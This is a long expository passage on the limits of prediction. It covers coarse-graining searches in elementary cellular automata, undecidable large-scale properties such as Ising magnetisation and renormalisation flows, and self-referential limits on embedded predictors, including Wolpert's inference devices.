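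Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude from such cases that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and attributes irreducibility to a failure to identify the relevant variables, using the ideal gas law as an example of order at the right scale. The automata support the weaker claim that an irreducible system can have some predictable coarse-graining, but they don't show that every such system has an informative one. Rule 146 has a fairly informative one, but Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no proof that it is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to be irreducible, and for it they found only the reduction to rule 0 and mergers that remove irrelevant detail.

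They did not know whether the sixteen failures came from limited computing power or from something deeper, though they suspected the former. A partial answer follows from the rule tables. Under rule 30, flipping the left neighbour always flips the result; for example, 111 gives 0 and 011 gives 1. Each of the other fifteen rules has the same property for its left or right neighbour. Under these rules, every pattern therefore has a predecessor, which one can build site by site, choosing each new site to give the required result.

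Song and Grochow (2020) point out in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* that a rule reduces to rule 0 only if some block pattern never occurs. For these sixteen rules every pattern occurs, so this easiest kind of coarse-graining is impossible at every block size. Every pattern also occurs for twelve other elementary rules, but those have coarse-grainings of another kind because their results depend only on whether the number of 1s among certain sites is odd or even. Song and Grochow left open whether the sixteen have any coarse-graining at all.

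### The cost of searching

A block of N sites has 2ᴺ symbols, and a projection maps each symbol to 0 or 1. Excluding the two constant projections, there are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 candidates, which is 14 for blocks of two sites, 65,534 for blocks of four, and about 4.3 billion for blocks of five. Each candidate may need checking against all 2³ᴺ rows of three blocks. Israeli and Goldenfeld could try every projection only up to N = 4.

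They also used a second search, which merges two block symbols and then makes any further mergers the single-value condition requires. If more than one symbol remains, the resulting projection is valid. Trying every starting pair will find a valid projection if one exists at that block size. At N = 4 there are only 120 pairs, so finding out whether a coarse-graining exists at a given scale takes much less computation than listing them all. The computation needed to check each merger still grows quickly with the block size, and the resulting coarse rules often have many symbols.

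Song and Grochow made the search for projections onto a chosen elementary rule much faster. Their algorithm assigns values to the block symbols one at a time and checks the condition as soon as it has enough values. In a search for a projection from rule 196 to rule 192 with blocks of two, setting P(00) = 0 and P(01) = 1 leads to a contradiction, so the algorithm can discard all four projections that begin this way. Sometimes the values already chosen force the next one, which saves more work. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to search all pairs of elementary rules, after removing symmetric duplicates. The last column shows the lowest count among the four versions of the algorithm they tried.

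| Block size N | Non-constant projections | Comparisons, trying every projection | Comparisons, Song and Grochow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.0 million | 0.73 million |
| 3 | 254 | 29 million | 8.0 million |
| 4 | 65,534 | 16.7 billion | 78 million |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | too slow to finish | 685 million |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | too slow to finish | 5.8 billion |

The faster method still needs nearly ten times as many comparisons for each extra site. The number of comparisons also depends on the order in which the method assigns values. The search from rule 162 to rule 170 at N = 6 took 500,000 comparisons in one order and 916 million in the opposite order, and Song and Grochow had no general way to predict the better order. They also leave open whether the problem is among the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. If it is, some brute-force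 search is probably unavoidable.

With this algorithm they searched every pair of elementary rules up to N = 7 on a laptop. Fifty-four rules still had no non-trivial projection onto any elementary rule at N = 4, but only 20 were left at N = 7. These were the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had failed to coarse-grain and four that they had coarse-grained, presumably with larger blocks. The search found 56 new coarse-grainings, all at N = 5 or 6. Of these, 32 lead to rule 0 or to rule 255, under which every site becomes 1, so more than half are trivial in the same way as the reduction of rule 110.

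Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, studied a different version of the problem, in which the coarse rule is not chosen beforehand. They too found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. A search that fails at one block size may still succeed at the next, and Song and Grochow had no general method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any size.

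### Approximate searches

Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, do not require the coarse rule to always be right. They derive it from a short starting line that does not contain every pattern. With blocks of two sites, they found 182 exact coarse-grainings among the 256 rules, and 322 coarse-grainings when they used a starting line of only six sites.

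Their best example is rule 186, which produces lasting diagonal stripes as well as triangles that soon disappear. The exact coarse-graining at this block size leads to rule 128 and describes only the triangles. An approximate one describes the stripes and leads to rule 170, which shifts the whole line one site to the left at each step. Weeks and colleagues judge the approximate description better, and they propose scoring coarse-grainings by mutual information, the amount of information that the fine and coarse levels share. Someone planning ahead would probably agree, since the exact rule is never wrong but describes only the short-lived triangles.

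Another way to relax the test is to allow a probabilistic coarse rule. *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata* (2019) tried this on lattice gases, automata in which particles move and collide on a grid. It found that the coarse dynamics were hard to keep deterministic, and several deterministic gases became random processes after coarse-graining.

Another method, which requires less computation, groups block patterns by how often they appear. Jain and Nichele (2025) explored it in one and two dimensions in *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA*. It can make large structures easier to see, but according to *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023), it is not meant to find shortcuts for the computation. A pattern can be frequent without belonging to a closed description, so counting frequencies does not test whether a coarse-graining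 is valid.

### Can the scale be known in advance?

A predictor could avoid much of this work by searching only promising block sizes. The 2006 paper suggests this may be possible, based on an unexpected result. The single-value condition imposes far more constraints than a projection has free choices, so valid projections should be rare. When Israeli and Goldenfeld picked four-symbol rules at random, only about one in 16 million had a valid projection onto two symbols. Elementary rules with blocks of two sites also give four-symbol block rules, but about a third of them had one.

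Their explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. They divide this by the length of the string, so a string with no pattern scores close to 1 and a highly regular one close to 0. The table of an elementary rule has 8 bits. With blocks of four sites the block rule has 4,096 entries of 4 bits each, or 16,384 bits, but a short program can still generate the whole table from the original 8 bits. Ignoring the fixed length of that program, the complexity of the block rule is at most 8/16,384, or 1/2,048. For an automaton with S symbols the general bound is

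K ≤ S^(3(1 − N)) / N,

which approaches zero as the blocks grow. In this sense large-scale rules must be simple, because they contain no more information than the small rule that generates them.

This bound follows from a direct argument. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that valid projections are common because block rules have low complexity. They could not prove this and turned to numerical experiments.

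In one experiment they sampled 10,000 rules for each combination of alphabet and block size and counted how many had a block pattern that never occurs. The share approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew. When they plotted the share against the complexity bound, rescaled for alphabet size, the results for different alphabets fell on a single curve. The curve rises more steeply for larger alphabets, which suggests a critical block size above which almost every rule has a missing pattern. But a missing pattern guarantees only a reduction to rule 0, so these results predict the scale at which trivial coarse-grainings appear.

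To address this weakness, Israeli and Goldenfeld generated random rules of limited complexity and looked for any valid projection onto two symbols. They then repeated the search with only projections that send half of the symbols to 0 and half to 1, which excludes those that single out one missing pattern. Valid projections were again more common at low complexity, and many of the rules that had them behaved in complex ways. The transition came at a slightly different complexity in the repeated search, so the right scale depends on the kind of description one wants. However, these rules were artificial, not block versions of smaller rules. A direct test beyond two symbols and blocks of four would have taken too much computation.

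Because the transitions are sharp, Israeli and Goldenfeld suggested that one may be able to know in advance which scales to search. The evidence supports this for large collections of rules, but not for a single rule. Their bound depends only on the number of symbols and the block size, so it is the same for all 256 elementary rules at a given block size. At N = 3 it is 1/192 both for rule 146, which has a valid projection, and for rule 30, for which these searches found none at any size. The true Kolmogorov complexity might distinguish the two rules, but no algorithm can compute it for every string. Even someone who knew the right scale would still have to find the projection.

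All these searchers also worked from outside the automaton. They had the complete rule table, and because their computers' memory took up none of the automaton's sites, they could run the rule from any pattern without disturbing the line. At N = 7, a full check of one projection covers more than two million rows of three blocks, many of which may never occur in the automaton's history. A predictor built from the automaton's own sites would have to check those cases using part of the same line.

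## Large-scale properties that no algorithm can decide

The searches in cellular automata took a lot of computation, but each check was finite. Some other questions about large-scale behaviour are undecidable, as a consequence of the halting problem, so no amount of computation can answer all of them.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice extended the halting result to all non-trivial properties of a program's input-output behaviour, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no algorithm can tell of every program whether the program has it. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program squares its input (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008, *More Really is Different*), or whether it accepts only finitely many inputs or none at all (Hadzilacos, 2024,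 *Rice’s Theorem*).

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program squares its input, and we want to know whether program M halts on input w. We can write a program that takes a number x, runs M on w, ignores the result and then outputs x². This program squares every input if M halts on w, and never outputs anything if M runs forever. The squaring test would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

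The theorem doesn't cover a program's length or whether the program stops within a thousand steps on a given input. These can be checked by counting the lines or running the program for a thousand steps. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program squares its input.

Such questions also arise for a physical system if it can run any program. The system's starting state represents the program and its input, and the system then evolves by its own laws until some feature of its state shows what the program did. An algorithm that could predict this feature from every starting state would also answer the question about programs. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main way researchers have found undecidable questions in physics. Its examples include idealised billiard balls that collide without friction and a single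 particle that bounces between mirrors in a box.

Undecidability is a different obstacle from chaos. A chaotic system magnifies any error in a forecaster's knowledge of its starting state, so better knowledge allows longer forecasts. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) quotes Charles Bennett as saying that in an undecidable system, even complete knowledge of the starting state may not reveal whether the system will ever enter a certain region.

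### The magnetisation of an infinite lattice

Gu and colleagues argue that many large-scale averages are no easier to predict than fine details, such as whether a particle ever enters a region. The title of their paper refers to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay in which Philip Anderson argued that large systems can have properties that are difficult or impossible to deduce from the behaviour of their parts.

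They use the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Spins sit on a square grid, each with the value 0 or 1, and each interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. The total energy is

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x,

where s_x is the spin at position x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between the spins at x and y, and M_x is the external magnetic field at x. A ground state is an arrangement of spins with the lowest possible energy. The lattice is infinite but periodic, so one finite block of interactions, repeated without end, describes nearly all of it. Only along one edge does the field vary, and there it fixes the spins to chosen values.

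A system can carry out logic by minimising its energy. For example, if two neighbouring spins have energy s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂, which is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ, then in the ground state the second spin copies the first, like a wire. Gu and colleagues show how to build larger blocks that perform any logical operation, with the input in the first row of spins and the output in the last.

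The encoding of a one-dimensional automaton combines three kinds of block. One applies the automaton's rule to three neighbouring sites, another copies a site's value for use in three neighbourhoods, and a third swaps two values so that wires can cross. The edge spins set the automaton's starting line, and each successive layer of the lattice holds the line one tick later. The ground state therefore contains the automaton's whole history, with time laid out as a second direction in space. If the automaton can run any program, the ground state contains the program's result.

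This shows that the detail of the ground state is undecidable, but not yet that its magnetisation, the proportion of spins equal to 1, is undecidable. Gu and colleagues connect the two through an automaton's "prosperity", the proportion of sites that hold 1, averaged over all ticks. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that can run any program, computations with different results release different numbers of gliders, small moving patterns that can set off endless growth. The prosperity can therefore depend on what the program does, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the prosperity is undecidable.

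Many of the lattice's spins lie inside the logic blocks and don't represent sites. Gu and colleagues therefore replace the copying blocks with "magnifier blocks". A magnifier also copies its input, but has a large interior whose spins all equal the input, 0 or 1, in the ground state. If magnifiers made up 99 per cent of the lattice, the magnetisation would differ from the average input by at most 0.01. With suitable magnifiers, an algorithm that could compute the magnetisation of every such lattice could be used to determine whether the automaton's prosperity is below one-half.

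Other magnifiers make other averages undecidable, such as how often two spins at a fixed distance are both 1. The correlation length, which measures how quickly the relation between two spins fades with distance, is also undecidable. Its value would show whether the encoded automaton eventually runs out of 1s, and no algorithm can always determine that.

These results concern the whole class of lattices, but even for a particular lattice there may be no proof of whether the magnetisation is below one-half. If some set of axioms could prove the answer for every lattice, an algorithm could search through all possible proofs until it found the right one, and the class would be decidable. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues give the example of a Turing machine with 7,910 internal states, which Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia described in 2016. The machine runs forever, but the standard axioms of set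 theory cannot prove that it does. Stronger axioms could settle this case, but other cases would remain unproved.

Gu and colleagues infer that no one can derive a macroscopic law for such properties from the microscopic interactions. Their argument supports the narrower claim that no general method can derive the values of these properties. It concerns variables chosen in advance and does not show that any lattice lacks a closed description. Israeli and Goldenfeld's 14-symbol automaton, for example, has closed coarse-grainings even though some of its long-run behaviour is undecidable.

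### Repeated coarse-graining

A result about renormalisation bears more directly on whether a system can predict which coarse-grainings will hold. Renormalisation coarse-grains a system repeatedly. Each round takes a description of how small parts interact, groups neighbouring parts, drops the detail that doesn't matter at a larger scale, and produces a description of how the groups interact. After many rounds, the description usually approaches one that another round would leave unchanged. Physicists use this limiting description to determine how the system behaves at the largest scales.

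The one-dimensional Ising model is a simple example. Suppose there is no external field, and let t be the correlation between neighbouring spins, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always equal). Spins two places apart have correlation t², so removing every second spin leaves a chain of the same kind with t² in place of t. If t starts at 0.9, repeating this step lowers it to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and then 0.03. For every starting value below 1, the limiting description has t = 0, so the spins are independent, and we can know this without running the procedure.

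*Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) studies a family of quantum systems on a square lattice whose destination under renormalisation is much harder to predict. Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf constructed the family in 2015 to study the spectral gap, the energy difference between the ground state and the next state up. A system is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount however large the lattice becomes, and gapless if the energies just above the ground state merge into a continuous range. In this family, whether a system has a gap depends on whether an encoded program halts, so no algorithm can decide which members are gapped.

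Watson and colleagues constructed a renormalisation procedure for these systems and proved four things about it:

- A computer can carry out each round efficiently.
- Each round preserves whether the system is gapped or gapless.
- The procedure always approaches one of two limiting descriptions. The gapped one resembles an Ising magnet in a field, and the gapless one resembles another standard model of magnetism, the critical XY model.
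- No algorithm can predict, for every system in the family, which of the two it will approach.

The last result follows from the others, since the limiting description shows whether the original system was gapped, and an algorithm for predicting that description would solve an undecidable problem. Running the procedure for a long time doesn't help, because no general method can calculate how many rounds are enough. Two systems with nearly identical descriptions can stay close for more rounds than any algorithm can bound and then suddenly separate. In chaotic renormalisation, by contrast, the separation grows exponentially from the start, and someone who knew the initial description exactly could still work out where it leads.

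Predicting which of two large-scale descriptions will be right is closer to predicting whether a coarse-graining will hold than predicting a magnetisation is. Anyone who relied on such a system being gapped at large scales would have no general way to check. Watson and colleagues can prove that each round of coarse-graining works correctly in both cases, but where the sequence of rounds leads is undecidable.

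### Which questions about validity are undecidable

For cellular automata, we can say more exactly which questions are affected. The table uses the block projections from the previous section, including the trivial ones onto rule 0.

| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this projection valid at this block size? | Yes, by checking every combination of neighbouring blocks |
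| Is any non-constant projection valid at this block size? | Yes, by trying them all |
| Does some block size allow a non-constant projection onto rule 0? | Yes in one dimension, no in two |
| Does some block size allow a more informative projection? | Not settled by the theorems below |
| Will this starting line ever produce this pattern? | No |

One could check whether an informative projection exists at some block size by trying blocks of one site, then two, then three, and so on. The search would stop if it found such a projection but would run forever if none existed. Running a program to see whether it halts has the same weakness, but this similarity doesn't prove that the existence of a projection is undecidable, because another method might be able to decide it.

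The natural place to look for a proof is Kari's (1994) version of Rice's theorem for automata, which states that every non-trivial property of limit sets is undecidable. An automaton's limit set contains every line that can appear arbitrarily late in its history. Kari's proof builds on another undecidable question, whether every starting line eventually turns into the same uniform line.

Guillon and Richard (2010), in *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, found exactly one exception among one-dimensional automata with two symbols: an algorithm can decide whether the limit set contains every possible line. Leaving out rare behaviour doesn't make the other properties decidable. Delacourt, in *Rice’s Theorem for µ-Limit Sets of Cellular Automata*, proved a similar theorem for lines that appear often at late times, and *Rice’s theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata*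 (2021) extends the result to sets that exclude atypical behaviour.

The exception that Guillon and Richard found settles the question about rule 0. A non-constant projection onto rule 0 exists at some block size exactly when some pattern can never appear after the first tick, that is, when the limit set lacks some lines. In one dimension, an algorithm can therefore decide whether any block size allows this projection. The same argument works in two dimensions with square blocks, but Guillon and Richard note that no algorithm can decide there whether every pattern occurs. The existence of a valid projection is therefore undecidable in two dimensions, although this result covers only coarse-grainings that keep almost no information about the system.

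Kari's theorem concerns which lines can appear after arbitrarily many ticks, whereas closure depends on how the rule turns one line into the next, so the theorem doesn't settle the matter for informative coarse-grainings. Rules 30 and 90, for example, have the same limit set, because every line has a predecessor under both. Under rule 90, a site becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and after two ticks it is 1 if exactly one of the sites two places to its left and right was 1. Keeping only the first site of each pair therefore gives a closed coarse-graining, which also follows rule 90. For rule 30, searches have found no coarse-graining at any block size tried.

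*Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (2009) points out that Kari's theorem cannot extend to every property of an automaton's behaviour on its limit set, because some non-trivial ones are decidable. None of these theorems determines whether an algorithm could always tell if an automaton has an informative coarse-graining at some block size.

### The objection that real systems are finite

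All these undecidable questions involve something infinite. The lattices have infinitely many spins, and the automata have endless lines and unlimited time. Questions about a finite system, like the three bits, are decidable. As Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out, this holds in principle even for 10²³ particles, though no computer could finish going through their arrangements. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) reports a related objection that the spectral gap result is meaningless because a real computer can calculate the properties of any finite quantum spin system.

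Gu and colleagues reply that physicists need infinite models to understand finite matter. Phase transitions, for example, strictly exist only in infinite systems, yet the concept is essential for explaining real magnets. This is a good reason to study infinite lattices, but it doesn't show that the magnetisation of any finite magnet is uncomputable. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues accept that undecidability belongs to the mathematical model and not to the physical system, since a measurement on a real magnet always gives some value.

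They add that undecidability in the infinite model can affect finite systems in two ways. The finite version of the problem may be decidable but take impractically long to solve. A system's properties may also change abruptly at some very large size that no algorithm can calculate in advance. The second effect matters more for judging coarse-grainings, because a description that works at every size tested may fail at a larger one. This is a risk for systems that grow, whereas for a system of fixed size the only difficulty is the amount of computation.

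Heat and noise may also limit how far the results apply to real matter. The proof by Gu and colleagues is about the lowest-energy state, which a real magnet approaches only at very low temperatures. They expect the result to hold at higher temperatures but don't prove it. According to Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, it is an open question which undecidable problems in physics stay undecidable when there is noise. A particular kind of noise makes one such problem, about a game whose players share quantum states, decidable but still very hard.

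### Does undecidability pass to subsystems?

The results so far apply even to a computer outside the system that has a complete description of it and unlimited memory and time. *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* (Bulin, 2025) claims that any subsystem that plays a functional role in an undecidable system becomes undecidable too. If this were true, a predictor could face a limit simply because it was part of such a system.

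Bulin represents a system A and its subsystem B by functions f_A and f_B, which give their outputs for each input x. B is "causally embedded" in A if

f_A(x) = z(f_B(x), ψ(x))

for all relevant inputs, where z and ψ are computable functions. The theorem states that if f_A is not computable, then f_B isn't either. The proof is short. If f_B were computable, one could compute f_B(x) and ψ(x), combine them with z, and obtain f_A(x), which contradicts the assumption that f_A is not computable.

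The proof works, but only because the definition assumes that ψ, the function representing everything the rest of the system contributes, is computable. If the whole is uncomputable and everything except B is computable, B must be the source of the uncomputability. The theorem is the contrapositive of the familiar fact that combining computable functions gives a computable function, although Bulin denies that it merely restates this fact.

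A property can play a functional role in an uncomputable system and still be easy to compute. Number all programs, and let h(x) be 1 if program x halts and 0 if it doesn't. Let b(x) be 1 if x is odd and 0 if x is even. Suppose a system outputs 1 when h(x) and b(x) differ, and 0 otherwise. Its output depends on b for every x, and b is easy to compute. But no algorithm can compute the output, since anyone who knew it and b(x) could work out whether program x halts. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the rest of the system is uncomputable, but any system that contains a simple part alongside a complicated one may also have a part that is much easier to compute than the whole.

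Bulin's definition of an undecidable system is also too broad. It includes any system whose function gives no output for some input, so a program that only loops forever counts as undecidable, although its behaviour is completely predictable. The theorem concerns exact answers for all relevant inputs, so it doesn't establish Bulin's further conclusion that models built from subsystems cannot, in general, approximate the whole.

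## Why a forecast made inside the system can be made false

Even without undecidability, an embedded predictor can be wrong because its forecast is itself an event in the system, and the system may react to it.

### A machine that does the opposite

Suppose a box has a red light and a green light, and when someone feeds in a forecast of which light it will flash next, it flashes the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence were part of the universe and had to feed its forecast to such a box. More knowledge or faster computation would not help, because there are only two possible forecasts and the box makes either one false. The box is simple enough to build on a tabletop, and it works in a deterministic universe.

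This is a diagonal argument, which proves that a predictor is not universal by constructing a case that does the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts. The name comes from the diagonal of a table that pairs numbered predictors with numbered boxes, where box 1 reads only the forecast of predictor 1, box 2 reads only that of predictor 2, and so on.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
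| Forecast by predictor 1 | green | green | red |
| Forecast by predictor 2 | red | red | red |
| Forecast by predictor 3 | red | green | green |
| Light that flashes | red | green | red |

The bottom row differs from the diagonal that starts at the top left, so every predictor is wrong about the box that reads its forecast. A longer list would not change this. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, describes the same pattern in mathematics. Gödel's proof that axioms leave some statements undecided uses a theorem that is provable if and only if it is not provable, and the halting proof uses a program that halts if and only if it does not halt.

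Predictor 2 is still right about box 1, which never receives predictor 2's forecast. The argument shows only that each predictor fails on some box, which may be a different box for each predictor.

### From Popper to Scriven

Karl Popper was one of the first to apply self-reference to physical systems, in a 1950 paper. Szangolies credits him with an argument that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour. Rummens and Cuypers are less convinced in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2009). They find three arguments in Popper's paper. Two concern how much a predictor can store and describe about itself, and the third borrows from Gödel. A computer cannot settle whether all the information it holds is consistent, so Popper suggested that it cannot predict today whether it will be able to answer that question about tomorrow's information.

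Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question. Printing the message is a physical event that is easy to predict. Their reply seems right. Popper's computer can print an error message instead of answering the mathematical question, but the question about the box is an ordinary one about which light will come on.

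Rummens and Cuypers say the better argument is implicit in Donald MacKay's papers from 1960 onwards and explicit in Michael Scriven's 1965 paper on human unpredictability. In a 1970 criticism of MacKay, P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans restated it in terms of the brain state of the person making the predicted choice. All of these writers describe a forecast that defeats itself.

Scriven's version differs from the box in that the person never sees the forecast. She has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, so she can work out the forecast herself and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

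In their 1966 reply, David Lewis and Jane Richardson took the outcome to depend on how fast each side can calculate, according to Rummens and Cuypers. Suppose the predictor works out that the person will choose 1. She works this out too and switches to 0. The predictor can allow for the switch, she can allow for that, and whoever completes the last step before the choice wins. To make the prediction false, she therefore needs both the same knowledge as the predictor and enough time to finish the predictor's calculation and act on it.

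Rummens and Cuypers consider three ways to read this race:

- If both sides need time for each step, the result depends on who is faster, and the paradox returns as soon as the person is faster.
- If both are infinitely fast, the forecast flips between 0 and 1 forever and there is no last answer.
- If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can win by waiting until the person has no time left to react, but this is hardly a forecast.

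They therefore require the predictor to write down its forecast P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time before the person takes action A. The person reads the forecast before acting, and the predictor succeeds if P = A. But a person who always does the opposite makes A = not-P, so success would require P = not-P, which is impossible. Calculation speed doesn't matter here, because the person only has to read the forecast. The objection about speed therefore applies to Scriven's version but not to the box.

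Rummens and Cuypers also ask what the predictor will do when it finds no solution. Suppose it always writes 0 in that case. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the person will choose 1. But the predictor cannot write 1 without making the forecast false, so the limit in this case is on what it can announce rather than what it can know.

### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Determinism seems to guarantee that a well-informed predictor will be right about the box, yet the box is designed so that the predictor must be wrong.

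Rummens and Cuypers resolve the paradox of predictability by distinguishing between prediction from outside the universe and prediction from within it. In a deterministic universe, an outside observer like Laplace's intelligence could in principle predict every event. It doesn't follow that a part of the universe could do the same, because its predictions are physical events with effects of their own. The argument is strong because Rummens and Cuypers allow the predictor exact data and unlimited storage and computing power, so its failure can't come from a lack of these. They also reject Scriven's conclusion about human beings, because a computer can take the place of the person who acts contrary to the prediction, and everything that happens is still fully determined.

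Ismael looks for the explanation in what information a predictor could have. She compares the box to a time-travel puzzle from the philosopher John Earman, in which a rocket is set to fire a probe into its own past. A safety switch prevents the firing if the rocket has already detected the probe's return, so the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't fire it. A consistent story is possible only if some accident always intervenes, like the banana peel that trips a time traveller on his way to kill his grandfather. Such constraints are familiar where time loops back on itself, but in an ordinary deterministic universe it would be strange if either the predictor or the box had to break down every time they interacted.

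Ismael concludes that no part of such a universe could have had the necessary information. In a Newtonian universe, the events a predictor has recorded never determine what comes next, because an unrecorded body might exert a force. They would determine the future only in combination with the fact that nothing else exists, which no amount of local observation can establish. Relativity leads to the same result because nothing travels faster than light, so some of the influences on an event even slightly in the future cannot yet have reached the predictor. In the abstract of a later talk, *Laplace Meets Gödel* (2024), Ismael extends the conclusion to every physical theory.

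Ismael's argument is broader in one way, since it also applies to predictions of systems that forecasts don't affect. But in a toy universe of a few bits, a predictor might be given the complete state and told that it is complete, and the box would still make the predictor's announcement false. Only Rummens and Cuypers' explanation covers that case.

A true forecast in the slot of a working box is a contradiction, so its absence needs no more explanation than the absence of a machine that solves the halting problem. But the contradiction leaves open why real predictors fail, and both explanations address that question.

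### Wolpert's inference devices

The box is a separate machine that someone has to build. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found a form of the argument that needs no such opponent. He starts from the set U of all worldlines, where a worldline u is a complete history of the universe, past and future, that obeys its laws. A predictor is part of the universe, so the worldline fixes everything about it. For Wolpert's purposes two things matter, and each is a function of u:

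- The setup function X(u) gives the way the device is configured, including its data, its program and the question someone has put to it.
- The conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one worldline.

Any such pair of functions is an inference device. The definition does not involve time, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

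Let Γ(u) be a quantity that differs between worldlines, such as whether the sky is cloudy or clear at noon. Each possible value γ gives a yes-or-no question, "Is Γ equal to γ?" The device weakly infers Γ if, for each of these questions, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer. This means that in every worldline where X(u) = x, Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example with only three worldlines. In the table, the quantity is the sky.

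| Worldline | Setup X | Answer Y | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 (yes) | cloudy |
| Second | 2 | −1 (no) | cloudy |
| Third | 1 | −1 (no) | clear |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" in both worldlines where that setup occurs. With setup 2, it correctly answers "Will it be clear?" in the only worldline where that setup occurs. The device therefore weakly infers the state of the sky, even though it can only answer no with setup 2. Weak inference is so undemanding that a device can meet the standard by accident or without any record of which question it is answering. This makes an impossibility proof stronger, because whatever fails the weak standard also fails any stricter one.

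The proof asks the device about its own answer. Let Γ be Y. This gives two questions:

1. "Is Y = 1?" The correct answer is 1 when Y is 1 and −1 when Y is −1, so it always equals Y. The device is right in every setup.
2. "Is Y = −1?" The correct answer is 1 when Y is −1 and −1 when Y is 1, so it always equals −Y. To be right, the device needs a setup x for which Y(u) = −Y(u) in every worldline where X(u) = x.

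Every setup occurs in at least one worldline, where Y is either 1 or −1. Neither number equals its own negative, so no setup works. Every device therefore fails to infer at least one two-valued function, its own conclusion. In the three worldlines above, the device answers yes, no and no, while the correct answers to the second question are no, yes and yes.

The question can be worded so that it seems to be about the outside world. Suppose a computer must answer at eleven o'clock whether the universe at noon will be outside a certain set of states. To construct the set, take every state of the universe at eleven in which the computer's display shows "yes", and use the physical laws to work out the state each one becomes by noon. If the laws never merge two different states into one, the universe will be outside the set exactly when the computer has answered no, so either answer is wrong.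 Wolpert points out that more time wouldn't help, nor would computing power beyond that of any Turing machine. The computer would fail even if its program contained the correct answer.

Wolpert takes this to show that Laplace was wrong, though only "in a limited sense". In the *Scientific American* article *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that the limit had always seemed obvious to him and that Laplace would probably have agreed. This is a reasonable reading, since Laplace never placed his intelligence inside the universe. In the same article, the physicist Philippe Binder suggests that physicists can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". The theorem does not support this, because it is about quantities that differ between the worldlines in U, and the laws are the same in all of them.

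Wolpert also proves that for any quantity there is a device that infers it. A second device may therefore be able to infer the first one's conclusion. But the two devices and any overseer that chooses between them form another device, which fails to infer its own conclusion.

The function in the proof is a coarse-graining with two cells. It sorts every state of the universe at eleven o'clock into "the display shows yes" or "the display shows no" and discards everything else. A predictor therefore can't avoid the limit just by forecasting only a few large-scale variables. In the three-bit system, P = 1 and P = 0 are the two cells of a coarse-graining. If P were read as the answer to "Is P = 0?", with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no, the answer would always be wrong.

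Wolpert notes that a device may even be able to infer a quantity Γ but not a coarse-grained version of it. For example, suppose there are three worldlines, each with its own setup, and the device answers no in the first two and yes in the third. Let Γ be the number of the worldline. The device can correctly answer no to "Is this the first?" by using the second setup, and to "Is this the second?" and "Is this the third?" by using the first. It therefore infers Γ, which specifies the whole history, but it cannot infer the coarser quantity Y, which is its own answer. The example depends on the weak standard, which counts a correct no as a success, so inferring Γ in this sense does not require determining which worldline is the actual one.

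### Two predictors, and forecasts with some chance of error

A system may contain several predictors, such as a firm's finance department and its auditors. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. He proves that two distinguishable devices can't infer each other. His later paper illustrates this with two people, Bob and Alice. Bob has to say whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob is answering no. Their answers match if Bob is right and differ if Alice is right, so they can't both be right. Because Bob and Alice are distinguishable, someone can ask them both questions at once.

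In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Three devices can each infer the next in a circle if each pair is distinguishable, but not if every combination of all three setups is possible.

Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can force another into any setup and correctly infer its resulting conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others, which he jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem".

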